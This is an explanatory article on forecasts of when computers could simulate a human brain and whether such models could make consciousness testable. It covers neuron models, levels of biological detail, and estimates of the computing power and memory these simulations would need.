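# When brain-scale computer simulation could make consciousness open to scientific study

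## The forecast and the terms it uses

A brain-scale simulation is a computer model with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. For decades researchers have tried to forecast the year computers could run one, usually by estimating how much computation the brain does and when hardware would be able to match it. Some hoped that scientists could then study consciousness by experiment, because they would be able to inspect every cell in the simulated brain.

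The best-known version of the forecast came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. In 2005 he and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project to rebuild a small piece of rat brain in software, cell by cell. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Markram (2009) said that a simulated human brain could follow within ten years. Ten years later, Orbiter (2019) noted that he had not succeeded.

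Work toward simulating the human brain continued after the forecast date. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (2026) presented a simulator running at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. That November, a Stanford group announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data its scientists plan to collect over five years. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project's feasibility and usefulness remain in question.

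### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It passes them to other neurons at contact points called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals. Each incoming signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane, which drifts back to its resting level if no more signals arrive. If enough signals that raise it arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires. A brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the cell's output fiber and triggers the release of chemicals at the synapses there. The neuron then resets, and the receiving cells go through the same cycle.

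*The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski) gives the human brain upward of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses. The neuron count is much firmer than the synapse count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, puts about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head with only a tenth of the brain's volume. For synapses it gives only a range, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the usual round figure of 100 trillion is at the bottom. The most precise estimate it cites is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the cortex.

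Most of these cells are quiet most of the time. In recordings from patients, neurons in the cortex and the hippocampus (a region important for memory) often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical cells reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. The firing rate affects how much computation a simulation needs, because delivering spikes to synapses is a large part of that computation.

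### Computing speed and memory

A simulation represents each neuron with a few equations and moves time forward in small steps. At every step, the computer calculates each neuron's new voltage from its old voltage and the input from its synapses, checks which neurons have crossed their threshold, and passes along the resulting spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as a typical step, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps.

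The arithmetic in each round consists of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. Engineers rate a computer by how many it can do per second, written FLOP/s. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), an article in the magazine Seed, gives the speed of Blue Brain's machine as 22.8 trillion operations per second, or about 0.02 petaFLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, reaches 1.74 exaFLOP/s, which is about 76,000 times as fast.

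Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, shows how a count of cells turns into a demand for computing power. Steve Furber, a computer engineer at Manchester, took 10^11 neurons with 10^4 inputs each, which makes 10^15 synapses. He had the neurons fire a few tens of times per second, rounded the result to 10^16 signals per second, and supposed that each signal costs the computer ten instructions:

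10^16 signals per second × 10 instructions per signal = 10^17 instructions per second

Furber's processing estimate equals a tenth of an exaFLOP/s if an instruction counts as one floating-point operation. For memory, he allowed one byte to record the strength of each synapse, giving 10^15 bytes, or one petabyte. He wrote that the processing power "can only be guessed", and his figure of ten instructions per signal was an assumption. His synapse count is also at the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

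A computer that is too slow to run a brain model in real time might take minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, but one with too little memory cannot hold the model at all. Chips must also exchange data, since a spike simulated on one chip may have to reach synapses stored on another. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw speed. A forecast that tracks only FLOP/s omits both.

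### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use a 2008 definition by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom to distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", words that many writers use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

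Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn to imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely produce a plausible invention, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

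The phrase "at some chosen level" means that a model may emulate the spikes that pass between neurons and leave out the molecules inside them. A model can also be called an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, a measure of how closely the model's predictions match a real brain. The term "brain-scale simulation" is even less demanding because it refers only to size, so a network of 86 billion model neurons with random wiring would qualify.

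### What "consciousness" covers

The word "consciousness" has at least two meanings that matter for the forecast. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Someone with a toothache has both, because they feel the ache and can mention it, think about it and decide to call a dentist. The two nearly always occur together in everyday life, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

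Access consciousness is easier to study than phenomenal consciousness because it shows up in what people say and do. Phenomenal consciousness raises what the philosopher David Chalmers named "the hard problem", the question of why any physical process should come with experience at all. In Lehrer's account, the philosopher Thomas Nagel is among those who think no amount of knowledge about neurons would explain how the movement of ions becomes a felt experience.

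Neuroscientists can make some progress without settling that dispute. Many look for neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given conscious experience. The definition specifies the smallest set because the activity of the whole brain is trivially sufficient, so identifying all of it would be uninformative. Finding a correlate doesn't explain why those events go with the experience.

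### Who has linked brain models to consciousness

Markram linked brain simulation to consciousness most boldly in his 2008 interviews with Lehrer. He said consciousness was "just a massive amount of information" passing among brain cells, and he saw no reason why a precise model of that information should not produce a conscious mind. He allowed that it might not, but thought that result would be at least as interesting because researchers would then have to ask what was missing.

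In the 2009 talk, Markram spoke of perception and reality and did not use the word "consciousness". He described a theory in which the brain builds a version of the universe and projects it around us like a bubble. He said philosophers had debated the idea for centuries, and brain simulation would now allow "systematic and rigorous questions" about it. He argued that if researchers stimulate the model with a picture of a rose, the rose must be somewhere in the model's activity. His team had looked at the raw electrical patterns, he reported, and seen "ghost-like structures", which he took to hold all the information about the stimulus. The next step would be to translate those patterns back into a scene that an observer could step inside. Such patterns would show that the circuit carries information about the rose, but the talk offered no test for whether anything in the circuit experiences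 a rose.

Others have been more cautious. The physicist Luis Bettencourt told Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?* that simulating the brain could help with cognitive disorders and "ultimately" shed light on how consciousness works. A New Statesman article expressed hope that such work may even reveal how brains create conscious experience. When the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a model of the whole mouse cortex in November 2025, Dueweke (2025) listed "understanding cognition and consciousness" among its uses, next to simulating Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. The announcement explains that researchers would study disease by watching how damage or a seizure spreads through the network, but it describes no comparable experiment on consciousness.

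Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* comes closest to giving a reason for the forecast. He writes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness, and that brain models could "perhaps" help draw the links and test hypotheses quickly. In his view, researchers could manipulate such a model as freely as any computer program, and it would still have the biological realism of an actual nervous system. Methods for studying living people are much more limited. Zanichelli and colleagues describe surgical patients in whom a dense electrode probe recorded about 100 neurons at once, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Magnetic stimulation from outside the skull acts on whole populations of cells and cannot target a single one. In a model, an investigator could record any neuron, silence it, and run the same second of activity again.

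Schons also led the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. In its preface, he and his co-authors describe the work as primarily technical and say that it does not address questions of consciousness, ethics or the preservation of personality. They return to consciousness once, in a table on the human brain, where they call it plausible that advanced models will transform the understanding of "how consciousness and personality traits arise".

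### The forecast as five premises

Combining these hopes with the arithmetic gives a forecast that computers will be able to model a human brain by some year Y, and that consciousness will then be open to experiment. Lehrer's profile of Markram contains nearly all of this forecast in a few pages. The argument has five premises.

1. A certain level of detail is enough. Every model leaves something out, and someone has to decide what. Blue Brain split each neuron into about 400 compartments and calculated each one separately; other groups reduce a neuron to a single point. When Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, Markram called it a "hoax" and a "scam". *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) traces the quarrel to the question of what it means to model a cat brain.

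2. A model at that level needs N operations per second. Furber's 10^17 is one value of N. The number depends on the first premise, as Markram's own 2012 essay, Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, makes plain: modeling the human brain cell by cell would take an exascale machine, and modeling it molecule by molecule would remain out of reach even then.

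3. Hardware reaches N in year Y. Forecasters usually get Y by extending the past growth of computing power into the future.

4. Computing power is what is lacking. "What is holding us back now are the computers," Markram told Lehrer. The neurologist Steven Novella doubted the ten-year date but shared this premise. In *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) he expected hardware to be the biggest limit. Markram did concede in the 2012 essay that nobody could measure all the connections among 100 trillion synapses. He proposed to generate them from the rules by which brains grow.

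5. A running model would let researchers test claims about consciousness. There are two versions of this. In Markram's, the model may itself be conscious, and whether it is becomes the experiment. In Schons's, the model is an instrument for working out how neural activity relates to consciousness, and it could be useful in that role without having any experiences.

The first three premises together give a date for a machine. A date for a brain model also requires the fourth premise, and using that model to study consciousness requires the fifth as well.

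Any one of the five can fail while the rest hold. If the chosen level of detail is too coarse, N may be an accurate estimate for the wrong model. N could be right, but chips could stop improving. A computer could be fast enough, but there could be no reliable wiring data to load into it. And even if a model reproduced every spike of a human brain, researchers could disagree for years about what observation would show that it felt anything.

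## Levels of detail in a brain model

A forecast that computers will model the gross characteristics of a human brain leaves open which characteristics the model must reproduce. A model that only has to show the slow waves of sleep can be much less detailed than one that has to store a phone number. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. More detailed models need more computing power but less theory, because physicists understand how molecules move far better than neuroscientists understand what a brain area computes.

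### Models of whole regions

The coarsest models in regular use do not represent individual neurons. A neural mass model treats a large population of cells as one unit and tracks a few averages, such as the mean firing rates of its excitatory cells, which raise the voltage of the cells they contact, and its inhibitory cells, which lower it. Mean-field models also track averages, but modelers derive their equations from a description of the single cells. To cover a whole brain, modelers link many such units with connection strengths estimated from scans. The Virtual Brain, a software framework used in the European Union's Human Brain Project, works at this level (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Digital Twin Brain*).

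A model that tracks only the average activity of excitatory cells and of inhibitory cells can produce a rhythm. Excitatory activity rises and drives the inhibitory cells, which then suppress it. With less input, the inhibitory cells also become less active, and excitation can build up again. With suitable settings, these models reproduce brain waves like those recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Networks of these models also reproduce how activity in distant brain regions rises and falls together in a resting person, and researchers use them to study transitions between conscious and unconscious states.

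Region-level models leave out individual spikes, whose timing may matter. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people recognize images faster than the brain could average firing rates, and that some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two spikes came first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. As of 2008, however, they thought the evidence that spike timing is essential was incomplete. Memory is a clearer problem. If a person's memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, a model without those synapses can't store them.

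### Point neurons

Point neurons are the simplest model cells that fire individual spikes. They have no shape, and a modeler describes each with one or a few changing quantities. The most common is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. Its voltage follows one equation:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it is changing. E is the resting voltage. I is the current entering the cell, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, and R × I is how far a steady current would eventually push the voltage above rest. The term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back harder the further it gets from rest. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the voltage responds. Spikes come from a separate rule. When V reaches a threshold, the program records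 a spike, returns V to a reset value and holds it there for a refractory period of a few milliseconds.

A model neuron might rest at −70 millivolts (mV), fire at −55 mV and reset to −70 mV, with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds and a resistance of 10 megaohms. A steady current of 2 nanoamperes makes R × I equal to 20 mV, so the voltage rises toward −50 mV. In steps of one millisecond, the first change is (0 + 20) / 10 = 2 mV. The second is (−2 + 20) / 10 = 1.8 mV, which is smaller because the leak now pulls the voltage back toward rest.

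| Time (ms) | Voltage (mV) | Change over the next ms (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.0 | +2.0 |
| 1 | −68.0 | +1.8 |
| 2 | −66.2 | +1.6 |
| 5 | −61.8 | +1.2 |
| 10 | −57.0 | +0.7 |
| 13 | −55.1 | +0.5 |
| 14 | −54.6 | spike, then reset to −70 |

*Integrate and fire*, a set of notes from New York University, uses a refractory period of 4 milliseconds. With that period added, this neuron fires every 18 milliseconds, about 56 times a second, for as long as the current lasts. With a current of 1.4 nanoamperes, the voltage would level off at −56 mV and the neuron would never fire.

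In a network, the current comes from other neurons. Lu and colleagues used this equation for a model with 86 billion neurons and gave each neuron four types of receptor, the proteins that respond to chemicals released at a synapse. An arriving spike opens receptor channels, and its effect fades quickly for one type and much more slowly for another.

Real neurons are less regular than the one in the example. Many fire more slowly as a constant input continues, fire in bursts, or spike when inhibition suddenly lifts. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* lists the basic model's failure to reproduce these behaviors among its limitations. Neuromatch, an online computational neuroscience school, adds that the model sums its inputs linearly and that its voltage changes more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does.

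Such a network can learn only if its synapses can change. Modelers often add a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weakens it if the order is reversed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple versions of the rule miss effects that depend on bursts or on how often the cells fire, so modelers have developed versions that account for several spikes at once or track the calcium entering the cell.

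### Ion channels, branches and molecules

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical model of the neuron in 1952, based on experiments with the giant nerve fiber of the squid. It tracks ion channels, proteins in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through. As the voltage rises, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out through its own channels, and the voltage falls. The equations generate the whole spike, whereas the integrate-and-fire model needs a rule to insert one. A modeler can also simulate how a drug that blocks half the sodium channels affects the spike, which the integrate-and-fire model can't do because it doesn't represent channels. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, calculating a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours at the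 time.

A model can reproduce a neuron's spikes without simulating its ion channels. Eugene Izhikevich derived such a model, with only two variables, from a mathematical analysis of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. In his 2004 comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the basic integrate-and-fire neuron shows 3 of the listed biological features, the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron shows 19, and his own model shows 21. His model needs about one percent of the computation that the Hodgkin-Huxley model does. A model gets credit for a feature if it can show that feature under some choice of settings, so the count doesn't measure how well the model predicts a particular cell.

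The Hodgkin-Huxley equations can describe a neuron as a single point, with one voltage throughout. Real neurons have branching input fibers called dendrites, and the voltage differs along them. Compartment models divide the branches into short pieces, give each its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbors. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a common guideline that the pieces should be 100 to 200 micrometers long, and 10 micrometers or less where a neuron branches heavily. These models can represent how an input's location affects the neuron. Two inputs that arrive together on one branch may set off a local spike there, but may not if they arrive on separate branches. A basic point neuron adds them up the same way in both cases. A detailed model can have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough to capture how the dendrites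 and the cell body interact.

Models of the cell's chemistry go a level below compartments and follow the concentrations of calcium, signaling molecules and proteins, which matter for changes at synapses that last hours or weeks. The most detailed models in use, called molecular dynamics, follow individual atoms. They usually cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect the method to supply numbers for coarser models.

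### Scale separation

All of these models rest on the assumption that the detail they leave out doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Scale separation, as Sandberg and Bostrom call it, would justify this assumption. It holds when events on a small or fast scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a simple summary can capture. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents in its chips, because the currents affect the computation only through the ones and zeros. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so nobody can predict the large flow exactly without simulating the small eddies too.

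We don't know whether the brain is more like the computer or the water. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several possible cut-offs for detail. A model might use a simple rule for how a synapse changes strength instead of simulating its chemistry, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could replace individual neurons with columns of cortex. In one result they cite, experimenters influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons. A difference in one cell can therefore sometimes affect behavior, which is a problem for models that track only averages. The result doesn't show that a difference in one molecule can do the same.

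The model doesn't have to match a brain spike for spike. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. Real brains are also noisy and respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's activity would then be something the original brain could have produced, even if it differs from what the brain did. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level of detail short of the whole microscopic system achieves this.

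Most experts polled at a 2007 workshop in Oxford favored levels 4 to 6 of the eleven levels of detail. Level 4 models networks of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and compartments, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states or arrangement of protein complexes. The poll was informal and the group was small, so it is better evidence that experts disagree than of which level is detailed enough.

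### The minimum for an emulation

Researchers can set a minimum standard for calling something an emulation without knowing how much detail is enough. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The human-scale model by Lu and colleagues shows how well a network of point neurons meets them.

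| Requirement | Lu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | Meets it, with 86 billion |
| Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Fails; a program assigns connections by chance |
| Diverse cell types | Partly; layered cell groups in the cortex, only excitatory and inhibitory cells elsewhere |
| At least point neurons | Meets it |
| Time resolution fine enough for spikes | Meets it |

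The model doesn't meet the wiring requirement, although its simple point neurons are allowed. The scans behind it divide the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide, and an average cube of cortex contains about 834,000 of the model's neurons. Scans can indicate how likely two cubes are to be connected, but not which neurons connect to each other. Any model of a whole human brain would fail this requirement today, however detailed its neurons, because nobody has mapped a human connectome.

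The standard is low in other respects. It doesn't require synapses that change, so a model that could never learn anything might still qualify. Schons uses a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for general readers. He notes that there is no official definition, but he calls an emulation "biologically faithful" only if it has neurons with several compartments, growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signaling systems, non-neural cells and a virtual body. A network of point neurons fails that test even with perfect wiring.

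### How much detail is enough

The case for coarse models is that the detail needed depends on what researchers want to explain. Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, argue that explaining how single neurons give rise to coding and computation doesn't require modeling every ion flow and protein interaction. Some of the best support comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, connected according to the measured wiring of a fly's brain, and Schons reports that they validated the model against known circuits for feeding and grooming. These circuits are fairly direct paths from sensation to movement, though, so one would expect their behavior to depend mostly on wiring. They are a weaker test of whether coarse models can capture anything that depends on mood, sleep or long-term memory.

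More detail doesn't guarantee a better model either. The OpenWorm project combined wiring data for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, with models of ion channels and a simulated body. Schons describes the behavior of this model and a newer one as limited and often inaccurate. The worm and fly models faced different tests, so they can't be ranked fairly, but the worm models show that adding ion channels doesn't make up for whatever else is missing.

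Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* argues that every neuron may in principle behave uniquely, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels. A network of identical units would miss these differences. Dendrites are another concern, since a single neuron with active dendritic branches can behave like a small network.

Most large models omit neuromodulators and glia altogether. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them and thought modeling their interactions was "probably crucial", given their effects on mood, learning, perception and consciousness. Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, pass waves of calcium among themselves and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Simulating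 them in full would require at least ten times as much memory, but the amount of computation would increase much less because glial signals take seconds or more.

Plasticity is the hardest of these to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulated brain whose synapses couldn't change would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. How much plasticity a model needs depends partly on how long it has to run. Growing new neurons, for example, takes more than a week, so Sandberg and Bostrom think a model meant to run for only a few days could probably leave it out.

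The level of detail a brain model needs depends on whether a summary of each process would do, but much of this disagreement is about whether the process matters at all. Dopamine, for example, could be essential, and a modeler might still represent it as one slowly changing number that makes neurons easier or harder to excite. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in synaptic plasticity, but Sandberg and Bostrom report that many may be redundant, carrying out the same few core functions. The neuroscientist Randal Koene took a similar position in a 2014 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*. He expected researchers to study proteins and molecules thoroughly in representative pieces of brain, and thought it less likely that they would have to map them all throughout a whole brain.

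That seems reasonable, but no one has shown that it works for a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail a strictly empirical question. They propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a faithful model needs. If removing a detail left the model's predictions just as good, modelers could leave it out. But a detail that can be left out for a fly might matter in a human, and Schons warns that generalizing from millimeter-sized animals to larger brains is speculative.

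### Enough for behavior and enough for consciousness

These tests compare a model with something researchers can measure, such as spikes or movements, so they can establish that a level of detail is enough for behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom treat behavior and consciousness as separate criteria for a successful emulation. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of human behavior and learning, and an "individual" emulation also has the memories and skills of one particular brain. A "mind emulation" has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom say it isn't obvious how far meeting the behavioral criteria would also meet the mental one, and they leave consciousness out of the rest of their analysis.

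If a brain model without glia talked, learned and slept just as a person does, researchers could reasonably conclude that glia are unnecessary for those abilities, and probably for access consciousness too. Deciding whether the model had phenomenal consciousness would still require a theory. A functionalist would have to say in how much detail a model must reproduce the brain's causal roles to have the same experience. On some other views, no simulation would be conscious, however detailed.

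The level of detail required is different if the model is only a research tool. A region-level model that reproduces the change in brain rhythms between waking and deep sleep might help explain that change, even though it doesn't simulate neurons. So "enough detail to study consciousness" could mean a few equations per brain region, or more detail than any behavioral test can establish.

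## How much computing power a human brain model needs

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about basic facts, such as how often neurons fire, but most of it arises because people were estimating different things. Some estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's cells or molecules, and others what a computer would need to do the same work as the brain. Carlsmith reviewed many of these estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and consulted more than 30 experts about them.

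### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers can measure the light that enters it and the spikes that leave through the optic nerve, so they know roughly what job it does. Moravec took that job to be detecting edges and movement in small patches of the image, with one patch for each of the million or so fibers in the optic nerve. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. He allowed ten detections per second in each patch, because people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that:

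10^6 patches × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec then scaled this up by a factor of about 100,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10^14 calculations per second.

With this method, nobody has to decide which biological details matter, because the program only has to produce the right output. But the retina does more than Moravec accounted for. As Carlsmith points out, it also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 calculations per second for each output cell. Some recent neural networks that predict the activity of single neurons, including retinal ones, use 10^7 to 10^10. Even at 10^7 per cell, the retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s, and the whole brain, scaled up in the same way, would need 10^18. But a large network may be an inefficient way to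 imitate a cell, and Carlsmith treats these higher figures as very weak evidence.

The scaling step is also doubtful. Signals in the retina travel almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex is full of feedback loops, so a piece of cortex may do much more or less computation than the same amount of retina.

Moravec's figure also isn't an estimate for a brain model, because a program can detect edges without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron. According to Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, Moravec assumed that the brain does many things inefficiently and that programmers could find shortcuts.

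### Counting signals at synapses

Furber multiplied neurons by inputs by firing rate to get 10^16 signals per second, and allowed ten instructions for each signal. Carlsmith found many estimates of this type, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, and traced most of the variation to the numbers people chose for synapses and firing rates. Some of those numbers were chosen casually. Foresight Institute, for example, multiplied 100 billion neurons by "up to" 10,000 connections and "up to" 100 spikes per second to get 10^17, then reduced the answer to 10^16 because the brain doesn't always run at full capacity. Because these estimates share a method, agreement among several of them is little evidence that they are right.

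Furber's rate of a few tens of spikes per second is probably too high. Spikes cost energy, and Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. With one spike per second and the usual round figure of 100 trillion synapses, Furber's calculation becomes:

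10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 instructions = 10^15 instructions per second

This is a hundredth of his original answer.

The ten instructions are also a guess. In the simplest model, the computer handles a signal with one addition, adding the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations to reproduce it. Carlsmith used a range of 1 to 100 operations per signal. Combined with his firing rates and a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

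The neurons themselves add to the bill. Synapses outnumber them by more than a thousand to one, so one might expect the neurons to cost almost nothing. But a program normally updates each neuron's voltage at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith's figures for 10^11 neurons show how much this can cost:

- Izhikevich's two-variable neuron: 13 operations per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds × 10^11 neurons = 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s
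- A single-point Hodgkin-Huxley neuron: 120 operations per 0.1 milliseconds × 10,000 steps × 10^11 neurons = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

All of these synapse counts are based on the assumption that a silent synapse needs no computation. If a program updates every synapse at every step, 10^14 synapses need 10^17 updates per second with one-millisecond steps, and 10^18 with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Two programs simulating the same network could therefore need computers that differ in speed by a factor of a thousand or more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing synapses only when spikes arrive, which they call event-driven modeling, reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in densely connected, highly active networks, because the program has to track so many events. Most simulation software for graphics processors still lacks the functions needed for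 event-driven modeling.

### Cost per model neuron

Another approach is to work out what one model neuron costs, including its synapses, and multiply by the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For a whole mouse brain, that comes to around 0.1 petaFLOP/s and one to two terabytes. Multiplying by 86 billion gives a figure for a human brain:

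- Speed: 86 × 10^9 neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Memory: 86 × 10^9 neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

On paper, El Capitan could handle this, with its 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

The human figure is rough, mainly because simulating synapses usually takes most of the computing power, and the number of synapses per neuron is uncertain. The human average is somewhere between 1,200 and 12,000, depending on which estimate of total synapses is right, and it may differ from the mouse average. Synapse counts also vary widely between cells. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each. Multiplying a mouse average by 86 billion neurons ignores these differences. A modeler who knew how much computing power each cell type needs could add up the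 types separately.

The range also depends on the choice of models. Zanichelli and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons for their simpler case. Their more complex case has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that temporarily weaken with use. Neither includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synapses, so a model built this way couldn't form new memories. More detailed neurons might need hundreds of compartments, and the computing power required would rise in proportion.

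The figures seem to rely on event-driven synapses as well. If a neuron had only 1,000 synapses and the program updated each one 10,000 times a second, those updates alone would take 10 million operations a second, more than the top of the range. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a human brain simulation that updates everything at every step would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, which in theory could exceed 100 exaFLOP/s at low precision.

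### Requirements by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each of their levels of detail in 2008. They multiplied the number of things a model has to track by the operations each one needs per step, and then by the number of steps per second. Carlsmith reports these results:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Averages for populations of neurons | 10^15 |
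| Spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 |

Most of the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop favored a level of detail between spiking neurons and small molecules. The supercomputer El Capitan is fast enough for the lower end of that range, but it would have to be almost six million times faster to reach the upper end. Whether existing hardware is sufficient therefore depends on whether the model needs to include chemistry.

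These numbers are very rough. Carlsmith noticed that the entry for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the list. With 10^15 synapses, ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second, the total should be 10^19, but the list gives 10^18. The uncertainty is far greater for molecular simulations. Markram estimated in a 2018 video that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules is more than ten trillion times higher. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of molecular model, but both are far out of reach.

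Modha's group at IBM estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. That same year, a journalist quoted Modha as saying that a computer comparable to the human brain would need 4 × 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith wasn't sure how Modha had arrived at the lower number. The two figures don't have to conflict, because a computer could be comparable to a brain without simulating one.

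### Counting communication

A computer that simulates a brain has to move signals around as well as do arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, a rating that engineers use for supercomputers. In the benchmark, the computer searches a huge random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take the test, but one can treat its neurons as the points and its synapses as the links, and count a link each time a spike crosses a synapse:

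1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared the brain's estimated score with the 2.3 × 10^13 achieved by Sequoia, then the best computer on the benchmark. The estimate for the brain ranged from equal to Sequoia's score to about thirty times higher.

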